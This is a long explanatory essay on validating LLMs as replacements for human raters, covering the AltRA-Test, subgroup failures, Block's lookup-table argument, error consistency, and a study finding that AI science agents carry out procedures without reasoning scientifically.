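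The test is closely related to pairwise human agreement. On the gaming forum, two raters disagreed on 20% of comments and the model disagreed with each rater on 16%. In a panel of three such raters, each of the three pairs disagrees on 20% of comments. If the model replaces one person, it is in two of the three pairs, and the average disagreement falls from 20% to (20 + 16 + 16) / 3, or 17.3%.

A model that beats pairwise human agreement therefore makes the panel more consistent, provided that it uses each label about as often as people do. With enough items, it will pass the test. Because of the margin, a model can also pass if it disagrees with people slightly more than they disagree with one another. Omar and colleagues' formulas imply a limit of 15% more, which on the forum would mean disagreeing on up to 23% of comments.

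An earlier procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, also compares human panels with mixed ones, but it tests whether the model is *indistinguishable* from a person. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the test replaces each rater with the model in turn and requires the panel's agreement to stay about the same. It bases the permitted difference on the gap between two separate groups of people. A model fails if it makes the panel either much more or much less consistent.

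A large enough win over pairwise human agreement would therefore count against a model in the Statistical Turing Test, but in its favour in the AltRA-Test. Both results are valid because the tests have different purposes. Being more consistent than people helps a model produce dependable labels, but makes it worse at simulating how people would respond.

### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues applied the AltRA-Test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of material, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 pairs, or 35%. When each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because keeping the best of several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

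Adding the model raised the panel's alpha in 49 of the 71 passes and lowered it in another 12, but by little enough to stay within the margin. So most of the passing models were at least as consistent with the raters as another rater would have been, but a pass alone doesn't show this.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 text models passed when rating restaurant reviews from one to five stars, but none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was, how severe hate speech was, or how lonely a writer felt. On loneliness, the human raters had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with the best model reduced it to 0.61. Gemini-3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one of the prompts. That is a reason to test it on a new task, but not to assume that it will pass.

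Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, because its correct categories are known. It contains small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. The average rater was right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of a model and a prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

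This is encouraging for tasks like sorting photographs, where people are nearly always right and agreement is a good guide to accuracy. It doesn't show what would happen when many people make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues simulated raters and models that tended towards the same wrong label, and the AltRA-Test still rejected nearly all the models that were noisier than the raters. But the simulated raters still chose the correct label more often than that wrong one. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that a model shares with its raters.

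A pass also means little when raters barely agree. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that answered at random. It never passed when the raters' alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when their alpha was below 0.05. At that level the raters are nearly random, so replacing one with a random program makes little difference. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the raters' alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets, including preferences between synthetic voices and generated videos, have alphas well below that.

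### What a pass permits

A model that passes the AltRA-Test can replace one label in a panel of three without making the panel much less consistent. Passing does not show that it can replace all three raters. Its three labels would not be independent, because any systematic mistake would appear in all of them, and the panel would have no person left who might notice it.

The alt-test supports using the model's labels on their own, but only where a single rater's labels would have been good enough. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three raters is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time is therefore a good replacement for one rater, but it is less accurate than the panel. A team that normally pays three people to vote on every item should compare the model with the majority label.

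Passing the test also justifies replacing a rater only on items like those tested. If a model will be used in several areas, Calderon and colleagues recommend testing it separately in each and correcting for the number of tests. About 100 items were often enough in both studies, so repeating the test takes much less work than labelling everything by hand.

Minority views can disappear even when a model easily passes the AltRA-Test, because the test replaces a random rater, who usually shares the majority's view. Calderon and colleagues point out that in work on hate speech, often only one sensitive rater from an underrepresented group identifies the offensive content.

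Omar and colleagues simulated this with two groups of raters who had different standards. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates. When the larger group dominated the pool, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they applied that group's standard more reliably than its own members did.

Omar and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem in the chatbot safety ratings that Elangovan and colleagues had also used. Four models passed when the test drew on all the raters. They then repeated the test within 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. All the failures were narrow, and a model tested 13 times is more likely to fail once by chance. But three of the four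 models failed in the same group, which is a good reason to look more closely at how they judge conversations that concern that group.

Testing each group separately is the most direct protection, if the researchers know who the raters are and have at least three from each group for every item. Otherwise, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items that even one rater flagged, or to the judgements of raters from the groups most affected. Either weighting requires someone to decide whose views should count for more, and that decision depends on the purpose of the labels, not on a statistical test.

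Omar and colleagues also offer a version of their test that, like the Statistical Turing Test, rejects models that make a panel too consistent. This version needs many more items. In simulations, only 36% of models exactly as noisy as the raters passed with 200 items, and 52% passed with 300. A pass would show only that the model had kept about the right amount of disagreement, not that the disagreement reflected the views of any particular group.

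## Do matching verdicts show that a model understands as people do?

A model can do a rater's work without understanding it, provided its labels are good enough. But "human-level judgement" suggests more than good labels. It combines three claims that need different evidence:

- The model gives the same verdicts as people.
- It reaches them in the same way.
- It understands what it is judging.

Agreement figures directly test only the first claim. Two systems can reach the same verdicts by different methods. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always return the same list but work through different steps.

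Researchers disagree about whether understanding requires a particular method. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language researchers on whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

### Understanding as a wide range of abilities

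People normally judge one another's understanding by what they say and do. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets problems, changes the numbers and asks for explanations. On one view, understanding is the ability to solve such problems and explain the answers across a wide enough range of cases. If a model could answer every question about abuse that a good moderator can, including awkward follow-ups, it would be hard to say what it still lacked.

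In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett in support of a similar view. Dummett thought that a Martian or robot that used a human language as we do would have as good a claim to know the language as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

A more cautious version of the view is only that behaviour is the best evidence of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework for collecting that evidence, in which researchers choose questions, acceptable answers and explanations to suit the subject.

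Anyone who holds either version should count a win on pairwise human agreement as weak evidence of understanding. The gaming-forum model has answered one question, "Is this abusive?", for each of 1,000 comments from one forum. A person who understands abuse can also explain what is wrong with a comment, say what change would make it harmless, and recognise an insult that nobody has used before.

Critics reply that people are easily impressed. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock replies. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But longer questioning usually exposed the program, so the example shows only that a test of understanding must be demanding. Block imagined a machine that would pass however demanding the questions were.

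### Block's lookup machine

Block's argument is about intelligence, which he defines as the possession of thought or reason, but it applies equally to understanding. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and a machine that stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new sentence, it searches again for conversations that match the exchange so far.

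The machine would converse sensibly for an hour, whatever anyone typed. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block does not require that process to be human. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. His argument requires only that at least one kind of process, such as looking up stored replies, rules out intelligence.

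Nobody could build the machine. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, it would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that if intelligence is *by definition* the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary counterexample refutes the definition. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the cautious version of the behavioural view. Since a real machine couldn't store every conversation, an hour of sensible replies to unexpected questions is still good evidence that a system is doing more than looking them up.

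Block's argument applies more strongly to a test on a fixed, published dataset than to open conversation. A lookup table for 1,000 forum comments needs only 1,000 rows, and a model that had memorised the majority labels would in effect contain such a table.

Anyone who thinks process matters should give a win on such items almost no weight until researchers have ruled out memorised labels and shortcuts, though it can carry some weight after that. Block accepts that we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, but points out that we may change our minds when we learn how it does it. His example is a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

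Other critics have tried to rescue the behavioural view, for instance by adding that an intelligent system must avoid searching through an exploding number of possibilities. Block replies that this restricts the internal process, which concedes his main point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct response to his paper, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, counts against its intelligence. Block had considered one possible gap in that behaviour, the inability of a machine with recorded replies to discuss this week's news, and answered that a castaway cut off for 25 years couldn't discuss it either.

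The process view has its own difficulty, because its defenders have to say which processes are good enough. Block admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" his machine lacks. An LLM is neither a lookup table nor a person, so his example doesn't settle whether it understands.

### How principled is human reasoning?

Critics often say that LLMs merely match patterns, whereas people reason from an abstract model of the world. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that contrast by giving 142 people and 46 LLMs short everyday scenarios and asking them to choose the likelier of two completions. When a bowl of soup was on the stove and someone turned the stove on, people and models correctly said that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, the right answer was "colder", but people and models often got it wrong.

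People chose correctly 71% of the time. The model whose results best matched theirs, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time. The kinds of scenario that people found hard were mostly hard for the model too, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate, at 90% and 87%, but matched the human pattern less well.

Studdiford and Lupyan tested 70 more people and repeated some of the questions. The participants tended to make the same mistakes again, and some defended their wrong answers, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

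Studdiford and Lupyan altered the activity of different groups of artificial neurons in the models. The models' match with people depended mainly on neurons that responded to the particular content, such as soup or a stove, and less on those that responded to the abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and LLMs rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

The conclusion is better supported for the models than for people. Nobody altered any human neurons, so the claim about people has to infer a similar process from similar behaviour, which is the inference in dispute. But the results do undermine one argument that LLMs lack understanding. If changing a single irrelevant-looking word can mislead a person who understands soup and stoves, the same mistake cannot by itself prove that a model doesn't understand them.

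### A kind of understanding unlike ours

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest a third possibility, that some machines understand in a way that people do not. In their account, people understand through concepts, compact mental models of causes that they can build from little data and use to explain, predict and imagine alternatives. LLMs instead learn an enormous number of statistical relationships between words. Mitchell and Krakauer think that LLMs lack much of what makes human understanding useful, but ask whether relationships learned on that scale might eventually serve the same purposes as concepts, or give LLMs abilities that people lack.

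Their best examples come from outside language. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which people cannot do by intuition. What such systems have learned works so well on new cases that it would be odd to dismiss all of it as a "shortcut". Mitchell and Krakauer compare kinds of intelligence to species adapted to different environments. Statistical models suit problems with vast amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding suits problems with little data but clear causes.

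The proposal risks crediting any successful predictor with understanding. A barometer predicts storms, but nobody thinks it understands the weather. The proposal therefore needs a test that a nonhuman system could fail, and Mitchell and Krakauer themselves call for new methods of finding out how such systems work.

On this view, beating pairwise human agreement is evidence that the model has learned something about how people label comments. It is only weak evidence of any broader ability, because a test that reliably reveals understanding in people may not do so in a machine. It also cannot support calling the model "human-level" in the sense of judging as people do, because the model may reach its labels in a different way.

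### Performance and competence

A system's failures can be as misleading about what it understands as its successes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Someone who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they expected it to fall.

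Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should make similar allowances, and describes three ways to do so:

- Give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network call a cat a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers made the networks view images through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them looked doglike to people as well.
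- Give people the machine's limitations. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they had to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such lists picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but fail suddenly when the patch shrinks a little further. Networks seemed to lack this sharp drop until researchers chose patches that suited the networks.

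Such allowances do not explain every failure. Nine image networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but performed at or near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. Firestone treats this as a real difference in competence, because the retina, the list of answers and the choice of images could not account for it.

Mistral ranked news summaries reasonably well but almost never gave the top score, so it may be a milder case of poor performance hiding competence. A researcher could test this by showing it examples of each score. If the scale was the only problem, agreement would probably rise. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites similar evidence that a task's extra demands can hide what a model can do.

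The distinction also applies to successes, since people and machines can perform alike for different reasons. Researchers may also score a machine or an animal against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

### Error consistency

If a model and a person work in the same way, they should tend to find the same items difficult. Geirhos and colleagues devised a measure of this, called error consistency, for tasks with an answer key. Suppose that two judges, $i$ and $j$, are right on proportions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the items. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

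$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

This is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer was right, instead of to the answers themselves. For example, a moderator and a model might each label 80 of 100 comments correctly. By chance, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. The result depends on how many of their 20 mistakes fall on the same comments:

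| Comments both get wrong | Comments both get right | Observed overlap | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

The two judges are equally accurate in every row, so accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the middle value as what one would expect if the model had copied the moderator's pattern of right and wrong answers on 37.5% of comments and been right or wrong independently on the rest.

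When there are only two labels, the observed overlap is the same as percent agreement, because two judges who are both wrong must have given the same label. A model can therefore beat pairwise human agreement with an error consistency of zero. Suppose that moderators are right on 80% of comments and share enough mistakes to agree with one another on 76%. A model that is right on 95%, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, agrees with each of them on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. Its agreement is one point higher because it is more accurate, even though it is no more likely to make mistakes on the comments that the moderators get wrong.

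That score of zero would not mean that the model is inaccurate. It is also hard for such a model to score highly, because it makes so few mistakes. Even if a moderator made all the same mistakes, the model's error consistency with that moderator would be only about 0.35. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend items that people and models both get right about 75% of the time. They also recommend using at least 1,000 items, because smaller samples give very imprecise results.

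Two moderators who apply the same rule but occasionally press the wrong button at random would share no more errors than chance predicts. Shared errors are therefore not necessary for a shared strategy when mistakes are random, although Geirhos and colleagues call them a necessary but not sufficient condition. This makes a model's shared-error score with people hard to interpret without the score between two people on the same items.

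### What people and models get wrong

Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories.

| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain | 0.066 |
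| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The two networks shared many errors with each other and few with people, even though one was designed to imitate the brain. People and networks also differ more in accuracy than two people do, which limits how high the middle figures could have been. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later, larger comparison of 52 networks and found that the gap between people and machines remained. Most of the differences between networks were too small to be reliable.

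Newer vision models share more errors with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from distorted images, reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45 and concludes that the differences from people are still "quite large". But each image had only one human response, so the study could not measure how consistent people were with one another. A score of 0.45 might be close to the consistency between people or well below it.

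Studies that use other measures also find differences between models and people. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), every model's pattern of errors on six chart-reading tests differed from the human pattern by much more than noise in the human data could explain. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent models describe scenes with far fewer errors of every type, but sometimes rely on different parts of the image than people do.

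The resemblance may be closer in reasoning tasks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models and people made similar proportions of different kinds of error, but that the order of the material had a weaker and less consistent effect on the models than on people. Similar proportions are weaker evidence than error consistency, because two judges can make the same kinds of mistake on different items.

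### Reasons, altered cases and unfamiliar cases

Asking a model for its reasons can show that it reached a correct verdict on poor grounds. For example, it might flag a threatening comment but cite a harmless word in it. A good reason is less conclusive than a bad one, because a model can give a plausible justification that played no part in its verdict, and people can fluently defend a wrong answer, as Studdiford and Lupyan's participants did.

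Researchers can check a model's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions, the same kind of edit that exposes shortcuts. If the model says a comment is abusive because it threatens another player, redirecting the threat at a monster in the game should change the verdict. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a 2024 response to a headline in *Nature*, calls for tests that vary both the wording of items and the concepts behind them.

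Unfamiliar cases make memorised answers less useful. The researchers could write comments about a new game using invented slang, and supply a glossary, so that the model has to identify abuse expressed in words that were not in its training data. People should take the same test with the same glossary.

If a model did well on all these tests, people who equate understanding with a range of abilities would have a much stronger case that it understands. People who think the process matters would also be more confident, because lookup tables and simple shortcuts would fail the tests. Another high agreement score on the original 1,000 comments would not give either group much more reason to think the model understands.

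### How AI agents do science

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, published in April 2026, examined models' reasoning directly. The study recorded more than 25,000 attempts by three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), which had tools for scientific work in eight fields. Some tasks had a fairly clear procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the model to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding chemicals to a solution to identify the ions in it.

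The best agents scored close to full marks on guided versions of some procedural tasks. On the broadest versions of two tasks that required hypotheses, even the best scored below 60%. The agents also had less than a 5% chance of succeeding four to six times in a row on these two tasks.

The researchers then broke a sample of the agents' written reasoning into steps, such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief, and recorded how the steps were connected.

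| Pattern in the agent's reasoning | Share of attempts analysed |
|---|---|
| Gathered evidence but did not use it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The study concludes that these agents can carry out scientific procedures but do not reason scientifically, and that tests of their final answers cannot reveal the difference. This seriously weakens any inference from good verdicts to good judgement. An agent that ignores contrary evidence may still be right on familiar problems but fail on one where that evidence matters.

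However, agents ignored evidence most often on the procedural tasks (82%), where they generally did best, and least often on tasks that required hypotheses (60%), so some of the unused evidence was probably unnecessary. The study also measured the agents against ideals of scientific method, not against scientists doing the same tasks. Real scientists also leave results unused and cling to favoured hypotheses. The 68% figure falls short of good practice, but without a human figure we can't tell whether it differs from human practice. The three models are also no longer the best available, so quoting these figures as a verdict on current systems would be the kind of mistake Bowman described.

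### Validating the labels by agreement

The researchers calculated these percentages from reasoning steps labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To validate the labels, they compared the model with human experts on 25 attempts. As reported in the first section, agreement was 95.7% between the model and the experts and 92.6% among the experts. The researchers therefore relied on the model beating pairwise human agreement to support their own measurements, although they warn against judging a process by its outputs.

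The labels have to be accurate, but the model doesn't have to understand science or work as an expert would to produce them. High agreement is reasonable evidence that the model applied the categories much as the experts did.

The percentages still make the evidence look stronger than it is. An expert had repeatedly revised the instructions and categories until the model's labels matched that expert's reading, which would tend to raise agreement. High percentages are also easy to reach when a pattern is rare. Only 7% of attempts contained several independent tests of one hypothesis, so a labeller that never reported this pattern would be right about 93% of the time. The study's chance-corrected figure for the experts, 0.853, does not account for this rarity, because it rescales their 92.6% as if chance agreement were 50%.

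Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models under study, so it labelled some of its own reasoning. Using a different model would help only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two LLMs both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The experts and the model could also share a mistake. For example, if both overlooked cases where an agent used evidence without mentioning it again, the 68% would be too high. The researchers could check for this by writing examples of reasoning, deciding in advance which evidence each one uses, and counting how often the model and the experts label them correctly.
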